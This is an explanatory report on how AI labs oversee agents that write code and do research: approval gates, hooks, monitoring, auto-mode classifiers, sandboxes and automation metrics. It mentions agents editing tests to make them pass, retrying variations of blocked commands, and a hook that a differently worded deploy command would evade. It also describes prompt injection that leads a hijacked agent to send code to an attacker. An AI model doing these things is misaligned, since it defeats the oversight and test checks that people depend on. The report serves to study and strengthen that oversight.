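# Which steps of AI engineering run without human approval, and why releasing a model still needs authorisation

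## The steps from idea to released model, and what counts as approval

AI engineering is the work of building and testing AI models and running the software around them. People used to do all of this work, but much of it has passed to agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, such as a terminal or a code editor, and act on the results. At AI labs and large technology firms, agents now write, debug and test much of the software, often with no person approving each step. But releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) still requires a decision by named people and internal review bodies.

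That contrast is easy to overstate, partly because "deployment" and "oversight" each cover several things. A lab can truthfully report that humans oversee all of its AI work even if no human approved the individual lines of code.

### One small change, step by step

Suppose a lab's chat service sometimes drops the last line of a long answer, and the fix is about ten lines of code. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, from Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, describes in detail who approves what between a complaint like this and a working fix. SDLC stands for "software development lifecycle", the path from an idea to live software. The playbook is Anthropic's advice to customers of its coding agent, Claude Code, so it is good evidence of how a vendor thinks the work should be done, but much weaker evidence of how it is done in practice.

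Somebody has to choose the goal. In Anthropic's scheme, a support worker could describe the missing lines to Claude, which asks about scope and constraints and writes up the problem. A product owner, who decides what the product should do, accepts or rejects the write-up. If they accept it, Claude turns it into a specification, and the product owner decides again whether to go ahead.

The next step is writing the code. An engineer starts a session in which Claude can read the existing code but not edit it, and Claude drafts a plan that lists which files will change, in what order, and which tests will check the fix. The engineer questions the plan, corrects it and accepts it. Claude can then work in "auto mode", applying edits without asking for approval.

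The agent also runs and debugs the code it has written. Anthropic advises starting a bug fix with a test that fails because of the bug. Here the test would request a long answer and check that the last line arrives. The agent must then make the test pass without changing it. A script blocks edits to the test file, because an agent that could edit the test could make it pass without fixing the bug.

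Evaluation is the broader work of finding out what a change or a model does, and code, another model or people may score the results. The ten-line fix needs little evaluation beyond its tests. Anthropic also recommends keeping 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work and rerunning them whenever someone changes the agent's standing instructions, to check whether the agent still performs as well as before. A new frontier model needs far more evaluation, because the lab has to learn what the model can do and what harm it could cause.

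The fix then goes up for review as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code. Continuous integration (CI) runs automatic builds and tests on it and can block it. A reviewing agent checks it for bugs, security holes and departures from the plan. In Anthropic's scheme, a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, must approve the change; the agent's findings alone neither approve nor block it. The owner's approval preserves separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. Merging then adds the fix to the shared code. Some firms sort changes into risk tiers that set how many people must approve each change, and the lowest tier may require none.

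Rollout puts the merged code into live use, often for a few users first. If answers start failing, a rollback returns the service to its earlier version.

Release, the last step, makes a model available to people outside the lab. The ten-line fix doesn't go through this step because it changes the software around a model that the public already uses, so users receive it at rollout. The lab makes a release decision only when it has a new model to offer.

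### Three things called deployment

"Deployment" has several meanings. Engineers say they have deployed a fix when it goes live. A lab deploys a model internally when its staff and agents begin using it in their work, whether or not a public release follows. In news reports, "deployment" often means the public release itself. Whether deployment is "gated", meaning that work stops until an authorised person or an approved rule lets it continue, depends on which meaning is intended.

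Whether deploying code needs human approval can depend on which system it is deployed to. Anthropic advises letting agents deploy freely in development, where no customer sees the result. In production (the live system), the agent prepares the rollout and a named release manager authorises it. The rules for staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, fall somewhere between the two.

Internal deployment happens on a large scale and mostly out of public view. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A lab can require approval before it first admits a model to its own systems. After that, nobody could approve every action of 30,000 agents, and Anthropic relies on automated monitors. The models used internally may also be stronger than any on sale.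 The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. A model can therefore do consequential work for a lab before anyone has decided whether to release it.

Public release requires the most formal approval of any step. Named people and review bodies decide whether to release a model by applying the lab's safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs. Labs mostly impose this requirement on themselves, as few laws require a permit before release.

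So a lab may let an agent roll out code without human approval and still require its leadership's consent before any model is released to the public. These practices do not conflict, even though news reports can use the word "deployed" for both the code and the model.

### What a person approves, and when

In the most demanding form of oversight, the agent stops before every edit or command and waits for approval. This is merely tedious for a ten-line fix, but agents now take on much longer jobs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a group that tests AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, could handle tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Engineers also run several sessions side by side. Anthropic warns that an approval prompt during coding makes all of those sessions depend on one person's attention, and recommends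 saving such prompts for gates like the one before production.

A person can instead approve a plan beforehand, as the engineer does with the missing-line fix, or a finished result afterwards, as the code owner does with the pull request. Between those two moments the agent may make dozens of choices that nobody sees. Approval of a result is only as reliable as the reviewer's reading of it, and a user study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju found that people trusted plausible-looking plans too readily. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, cites that study to argue that the human checkpoint belongs at the step nobody can undo.

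Someone can also approve a whole class of cases in advance by setting a rule. Anthropic's playbook does this with hooks and runbooks. Hooks are scripts that run before the agent acts and can allow the action, block it, or pause it until a person answers. Runbooks are written procedures for known problems. For example, if server errors climb three standard deviations above their usual level just after a rollout, the agent may start the rollback by itself. In a sense, a person approved that rollback, but perhaps months earlier and without knowing which change it would undo.

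A rule of this kind applies only to actions that match its wording. The playbook's sample production hook looks for commands that contain both "deploy" and "production", and blocks them if an approval variable is empty. It does not check who set the variable, and a deployment command worded differently would pass. Anthropic adds other barriers, such as withholding production credentials from agents, so a real system may not have this gap. The hook does run every time, whereas a written instruction, as Anthropic concedes, makes the agent likely to comply but does not force it to.

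Monitoring means watching actions as or after they happen, with no person approving each one first. Mint describes two systems at Anthropic. One checks every agent action before it runs and can block it, so it also acts as an automatic gate. The other examines records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. Later review can limit the damage and help prevent a repeat, but it cannot stop an action that has already finished, and some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone.

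Accountability, meaning who must answer for an outcome, is separate from all of these. A person can be accountable without having approved any particular action. In Anthropic's playbook, the logs attribute what a session does to the engineer who ran it. An engineer who leaves three sessions working over lunch is answerable for every edit those sessions make, including edits nobody has read. This gives the engineer a reason to review the edits and gives investigators a place to start, but it isn't evidence that anyone reviewed them.

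Three common phrases summarise these distinctions. Macedo defines a human as "in the loop" if they approve every consequential action before it runs, "on the loop" if they watch alerts or a dashboard and step in only for exceptions, and "out of the loop" if the agent acts alone with occasional guidance.

Whether a human stays in the loop depends on which actions count as "consequential". Auto mode takes the engineer out of the loop for most of the job if every edit to the chat service counts, but not if only the production rollout does. On the second reading, Anthropic's playbook can recommend auto mode for routine work and still describe humans as in the loop without contradiction. A claim that a human is in the loop is therefore not very informative unless it names the action the human approves.

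### A scale for automation

How much of the work AI does is a separate question. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a way to rate this. Its title refers to O\*NET, a database that breaks American jobs down into tasks. The paper lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and development, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far Epoch AI's researchers thought current AI automates it. Anthropic has since adopted the 0 to 5 scale for its own reporting, with the levels labelled AL0 to AL5.

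| Level | Name | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing. |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps occasionally, with lookups or polishing text; people do the work as before. |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives, and reviews everything. |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces. |
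| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement. |

If the engineer tells the agent which function to repair and puts the pieces together, the missing-line fix is at AL3. If the engineer types "long answers lose their last line, fix it" and later approves the result, it is at AL4. Human approval is part of the definition of AL4, so a high score on the scale does not mean that approval gates are gone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures the share of research that AI performs separately from the oversight of AI agents.

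Epoch AI and Anthropic define the top level, AL5, differently. Epoch AI's wording, "little or no human involvement", allows for a person who glances at the fix before it goes live. Anthropic's version, as Mint reports it, is stricter and requires the AI to find the problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution without a person. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August and none at AL5. "Deploy" here most naturally means putting a solution to work, as with the chat fix, so a lab could reach AL5 on many tasks while its leadership still decided on every public release.

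Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective", and careful raters could well disagree about whether a task belongs at AL3 or AL4. The scale also applies to individual tasks, so a lab's overall figure does not show which steps still require a person.

### Where designers put the human

Macedo's July 2026 study of loop specifications comes closer to that question. A loop specification is a reusable document that a person gives an agent in place of step-by-step prompts. It sets out what starts the work, the goal, how to check the result, when to stop, and what to remember between rounds. Macedo read fifty of these in the Loop Library, a public catalogue, and classified them by hand.

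Human approval appears in 36% of the loops, which would be 18 of the 50, mostly before actions that destroy something, touch production, spend money or reach outside the organisation. Only one loop relies mainly on a human to check the result, while 35 rely on a deterministic test or a fixed rule. But a person starts 39 of the 50 by hand. In the typical design in this catalogue, a human starts the job and software decides when it is done.

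The 36% figure is less well supported than the other numbers. Macedo gives it only in the discussion section and attributes it to the results section, which contains no such count. Macedo also does not list human approval among the features recorded for each loop. One person did all the coding, using a single catalogue that is not a random sample, and Macedo acknowledges that another coder might have classified some loops differently.

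Even with better coding, the figure would have another limit, because the catalogue holds designs that Macedo did not run. It shows how many designs call for approval somewhere, but not how much each is used, so a popular loop with no approval step could account for more real work than the other 18 combined. A person may still review that loop's output, since it may arrive as a pull request that a code owner has to read.

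## How much of AI development runs without a person, by the labs' own measures

Better evidence of actual use comes from the AI labs' records of what their own agents do. Three labs published figures in autumn 2026. OpenAI estimated that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Anthropic classified 26% of its AI research and development as AL4. Google DeepMind found that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figures can't be used to rank the labs because each lab measured something different.

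### Research tasks that agents finish unaided

OpenAI has published two reports titled *Research acceleration*. The first, subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, came out in September 2026. The second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, came out in November and contains the 46% figure.

Both reports track tasks that researchers hand to coding agents. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It sorted tasks by how long a person would probably need, so an agent may finish a "four-to-eight-hour task" much faster. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

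The measured success rate leaves out uncertain outcomes. Vague requests, such as finding out why a model has got worse at chemistry, are harder to score than requests to restart a failed job. If agents also do worse on vague requests, the measured rate will be too high.

Between March and October, OpenAI's estimate of unaided success rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's headline figures with other figures from the November report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories may overlap.

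| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to notice and report problems. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, and its faults may appear only under heavy use. This difference probably explains part of the gap. TechRadar also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A classifier could miss these mistakes just as a hurried reader could, which would make the measurement less reliable.

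The September report also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months. That count does not separate a one-line correction from a complete change of plan, so it gives only a rough idea of how much help the agents needed. By October, agents would have completed about one in three tasks of this length without human help.

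OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The rise since March may also overstate how much the models improved. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the gain could come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose, as a made-up example, that researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, and that success stayed at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code. If monitoring made up a tenth of the tasks in March and half of them in October, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 52% with no improvement in the model.

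In January, most of the agents' output at OpenAI went to research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at which agents succeed most often, had grown notably. That shift would tend to raise the overall success rate, but researchers had also begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower it. To separate these effects from real improvement, OpenAI would have to recalculate the rate for a fixed mix of tasks.

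Some of OpenAI's evidence does not depend on the classifier. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. These declines are consistent with the high success rate for technical questions, but they do not measure how often the agents' answers were right.

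Agents can also run without a person watching and still fail. Infobae reports that by October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as a workday, so each researcher's agents were running for more than 45 hours per day in total. Nobody could watch all of that as it happened, so most agent work at OpenAI, measured by running time, must proceed unwatched, whether or not it succeeds.

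People still supply most of the central ideas. OpenAI asked researchers where the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. Pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These accounts rely on memory, and it is hard to divide the credit for an idea that came out of a conversation.

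### The share of work that AI leads

OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks that someone gave to an agent. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index is meant to cover all of Anthropic's research and development, including work that people do themselves.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured automation in its own AI development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific categories. Claude investigated how the company carries out these tasks and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude evaluator then assigned the automation levels.

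Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3 itself.

The scale's steps may exaggerate the large jump since February by making a gradual change look sudden. If engineers slowly give Claude longer instructions and fewer corrections, a category of work can stay at AL3 for months and then move to AL4 all at once. If several large categories moved together, the index would rise suddenly. With so much work still at AL3, the index could jump again even if the models improve only steadily.

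Anthropic acknowledges some of the method's weaknesses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions two, the lack of a standard methodology and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work. Using a separate Claude for the final rating prevents a single session from grading its own findings, but the two sessions could still share a bias if they run on similar models.

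A rater who works from documents could also give AI too much credit, because an agent logs everything it does in detail, while an engineer who rejects several bad approaches may write nothing down. It would help if people who know the work rated a sample of the same tasks, since the size of any disagreement would show how far to trust the index.

Anthropic's figure for AL5, the level at which work runs without a person, is zero. The 26% figure, even if accurate, is for AL4, where work still has human approval.

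### Code changes that still need a person

At Google DeepMind, the share of pull requests that engineers delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article on the lab's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The 88% that still needed a person is evidently the remainder.

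AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, so many of the 88% of changes that were not fully delegated must still contain a good deal of AI-written code. Even a change written entirely by an agent falls outside the 11.9% if an engineer had to redirect the agent halfway through. DeepMind says a person checks every change before release, including those that were fully delegated.

DeepMind also asked whether all this was speeding up its research, and found no significant end-to-end speed-up. The lab surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked its models on an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, about 30% faster than the 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only a few months of data, a real speed-up of that size could easily be missed, so the result is weak evidence against acceleration.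 Argon itself scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

Google's leaders have been more enthusiastic. Around the time of the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create the next Gemini. In November the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the capabilities of DeepMind's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He added that Google would keep human oversight of the process.

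Things may have changed between October and November, since Google released some of the models in question after the Argon report. But Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that Kavukcuoglu gave no details of how Google uses self-improvement, and that he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier. The October report at least contains numbers readers can examine. The interview is better evidence of what DeepMind's management believes than of how much work its agents do alone.

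### How one job would score at each lab

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to build a new test environment, a job that would take a person about five hours. Halfway through, the researcher notices that the agent is scoring the wrong quantity and corrects the agent. The agent finishes, and the researcher approves the pull request.

This job counts as AI-led at Anthropic but as dependent on a person at OpenAI and DeepMind. It fits Anthropic's AL4, which allows for a person who supervises and corrects. It is not an unaided success under OpenAI's November measure, because a person stepped in. At DeepMind it would join the 88% of changes that needed human help.

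| Lab | What it counts | When AI gets the credit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tasks given to agents | The agent succeeds without help | Work that nobody delegated |
| Anthropic | R&D work found in internal records | AI completes most of the task, under supervision (AL4) | Work that left no written trace |
| Google DeepMind | Pull requests | An engineer delegates the whole change | Work that produces no code |

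Each measure leaves out important work. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what agents produce because people mostly do it themselves, so the success rates are weak evidence of whether agents could take it over. DeepMind's count of pull requests would not include a long argument over which model to train, even if that argument mattered more than a hundred code changes.

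Staff also change their habits as models improve, and this affects each measure differently. If OpenAI's researchers give a new model harder tasks, its success rate may fall even though the agents are doing more. The same decision would tend to raise Anthropic's index, which is meant to capture that shift. At DeepMind, engineers might start delegating many small fixes that nobody had bothered to make before, which would raise the share of fully delegated pull requests while difficult changes still took as much human work as before.

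### What outside reviewers could check

The labs chose these measures themselves, and outsiders cannot repeat most of them. METR, the evaluation group that tested Claude Mythos Preview on long tasks, has examined Anthropic's evidence more closely.

In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's account of automated research in its February risk report, which drew on a survey of Anthropic staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that matters more when few people take part. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answer options. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also cites the group's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Much the same criticism applies to DeepMind's survey of 12 senior staff.

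METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A lab with nothing at AL5 might still be developing models much faster than before, so a measure of automation cannot replace a measure of speed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore looked at speed directly. Over 11 weeks, the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

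METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. Unreleased models affected the result, and thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

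The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to open-ended research. Agents still failed at open-ended research in the trials that *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes.

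METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff report much bigger gains. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may be overestimating, and even if they are right about their own tasks, the lab as a whole would speed up by much less. For example, if AI made half the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would take about 54% of the original time, a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times. OpenAI similarly argues in its September report that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

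It is less clear how much of this acceleration came from AI working alone. The Indian Express reports that METR found people remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, but that it also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, in a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

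Readers cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. The concern about other labs is reasonable if acceleration is dangerous, but the redactions leave the public having to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage.

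KSL quotes METR, which had seen both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, as saying that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

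Most other evidence on the subject reaches the public only when a company decides to publish it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these disclosures "patchy" and argues for collecting indicators more systematically. Some useful indicators would not require anybody to rate a task from 0 to 5. A lab could publish how its researchers divide their time, which would show where people are still needed. It could also report how much of its research budget goes to computing and other capital rather than to staff, a figure its accountants could check. Counts of incidents in which AI systems undermined human control would help show whether oversight was keeping up. OpenAI wants the law to require labs to track and publish their progress towards AI that improves itself.

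## Writing and debugging code between approvals

Much of the work the labs measured happens in coding sessions, where an agent may take dozens or hundreds of actions between human decisions. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve those actions one at a time unless they changed the settings. New sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans now default to auto mode, in which a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, determines which actions may go ahead.

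### The coding loop

A language model only produces text, so a coding agent also needs a program that turns some of that text into actions. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to read a file or run a command. The program carries out the request and adds the output to what the model reads next. These steps repeat until the model finishes or stops to ask a question, or the user interrupts. At an approval prompt, the program shows the user the command and waits for approval before running it.

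When the chat service drops the last line of long answers, the agent reads the bug report, finds the function that sends answers to the browser, and writes a plan. Once the engineer accepts the plan, the agent writes a failing test, edits the function and runs the test again. The test might still fail, with error output showing that the whole answer arrives but a second function trims it before display. The agent then edits that function too. The new test now passes, but an older one fails because the trimming had also removed a stray blank line. The agent edits the code and runs the tests again, then pushes the change to the shared repository and opens a pull request.

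| Step | Person's part with manual approval | Person's part in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the task and the code | Sets the task | Sets the task |
| Plan | Accepts or rejects the plan | Accepts or rejects the plan |
| Edit files | Approves each edit | None |
| Run tests | Approves each command | None, unless the agent asks after a block |
| Read the error, fix, repeat | Approves every new edit and command | None, unless the agent asks after a block |
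| Open a pull request | Approves the push, then reviews the change | Reviews the change |

Most of the approvals that are no longer needed were for repeated edits and test runs. Each round of debugging involves at least one edit and one test run, so a bug that takes six rounds to fix would once have needed at least twelve approvals.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Typically, people still made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction.

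Most unattended stretches are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a median of about 45 seconds between Claude starting work and stopping. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. These figures predate the switch to auto mode.

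Agents do some of their own checking before anyone sees a pull request. On the Claude Code team, Claude runs the tests and the build, and then another agent that has not seen the conversation reads the change, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* (2026). This second agent is less likely to share the assumptions of the one that wrote the code. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude also looks for security problems while it writes. When an agent finds a new kind of bug, the team updates the instructions that later sessions read.

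### Permission designs

Asking a human to approve every action is slow. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents waiting for human input cause 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

Users can cut the number of prompts by writing allow-rules, which permanently approve a type of command. A rule can be narrow, such as one that lets the agent run one project's tests, but a rule that lets it run any Python program permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

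A plan is easier to judge than two hundred separate commands, but it covers only what the agent expected to do. In the chat example, the plan did not mention the second function, so the engineer never approved the edit that fixed the bug. Anthropic's playbook tells engineers to update the plan in the same commit whenever the work differs from it, and suggests a script to enforce this. The reviewer can then see the change, but only after the agent has made it.

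Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how auto mode uses a classifier in place of a human approver. The user's permission rules apply first, except that auto mode sets aside allow-rules as broad as the Python one. The classifier then screens each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. For a push, it checks the destination first, because a push that is routine when it goes to the team's private repository can be a leak when it goes to a public one.

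If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval so that the agent can't keep trying variations on a forbidden command indefinitely.

The classifier should also never approve "hard denies", even at the user's request. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is one example. To do this, a user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

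Bypass mode removes the approval prompts without replacing them with a classifier. OpenAI's Codex offers a similar choice between Auto-review, which screens actions, and Full Access.

A sandbox limits what any action can reach, so less depends on judging each action correctly. Clinton explains that Anthropic's engineers code on remote virtual machines that can connect only to approved internet addresses. This helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A hijacked agent might try to send the company's code to the attacker, but the connection would fail unless the attacker could use an approved address.

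The sandbox does not protect systems that the agent is meant to reach, and the agent is now meant to reach more of them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives Claude access that would let it take down an internal service, which Anthropic would have rejected a year earlier. Better models and safeguards have made a failure less likely, but wider access means a failure could do more damage.

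### What people do with approval prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but the figure alone is weak evidence of that, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reader would approve those too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they object more often when they have something substantial to read, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

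By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. For many users, then, auto mode replaced a setup with no review at all. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were moving towards skipping the checks altogether.

Experienced users turn off approval prompts more often. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of Claude's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping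 in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% may well reflect closer attention, but it could also have happened without it. People who have turned off the prompts can no longer object by refusing one, so they interrupt instead. They interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%).

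Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval for an action in only 11%. These percentages are rough because Claude classified the stops.

Supervision also decreases as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Few people would approve every step of writing a compiler, though approving a one-line edit is easy.

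To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

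Having a person also check the commands the classifier allowed would have caught few of the dangerous ones it missed. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, the testers had refused only 6, or about one in twenty.

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where mistakes would have done them little harm. An engineer who knows which database holds the customers' records would probably catch more dangerous commands, but would have to catch them more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier.

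The evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions. If the systems had flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 auto mode sessions, for example, auto mode would have slightly more of these harms overall, about 7 per 10,000 sessions compared with 6.

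Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from fixing known weaknesses.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode, so the classifier could add little protection. The effect of screening is easier to see in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on that model succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

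Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, such as an agent clearing a production database. An attacker can keep trying until something gets through, so a miss rate that is tolerable for accidents may be too high for attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

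### How much of the code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code first appeared in February 2025. @IT reports that the share on the Claude Code team had reached about 90% by October. In April 2026, Google put AI's share of its new code at 75%.

Other figures count pull requests or merges, so they aren't directly comparable. GitHub reports that agents opened over 40% of pull requests in October 2026. An internal agent lands 65% of the Claude Code product team's pull requests. Anthropic staff can also question and give work to an agent called Claude Tag. Clinton says an internal version of it merges more than half of all the company's code, while engineers set the direction and are responsible for final approval.

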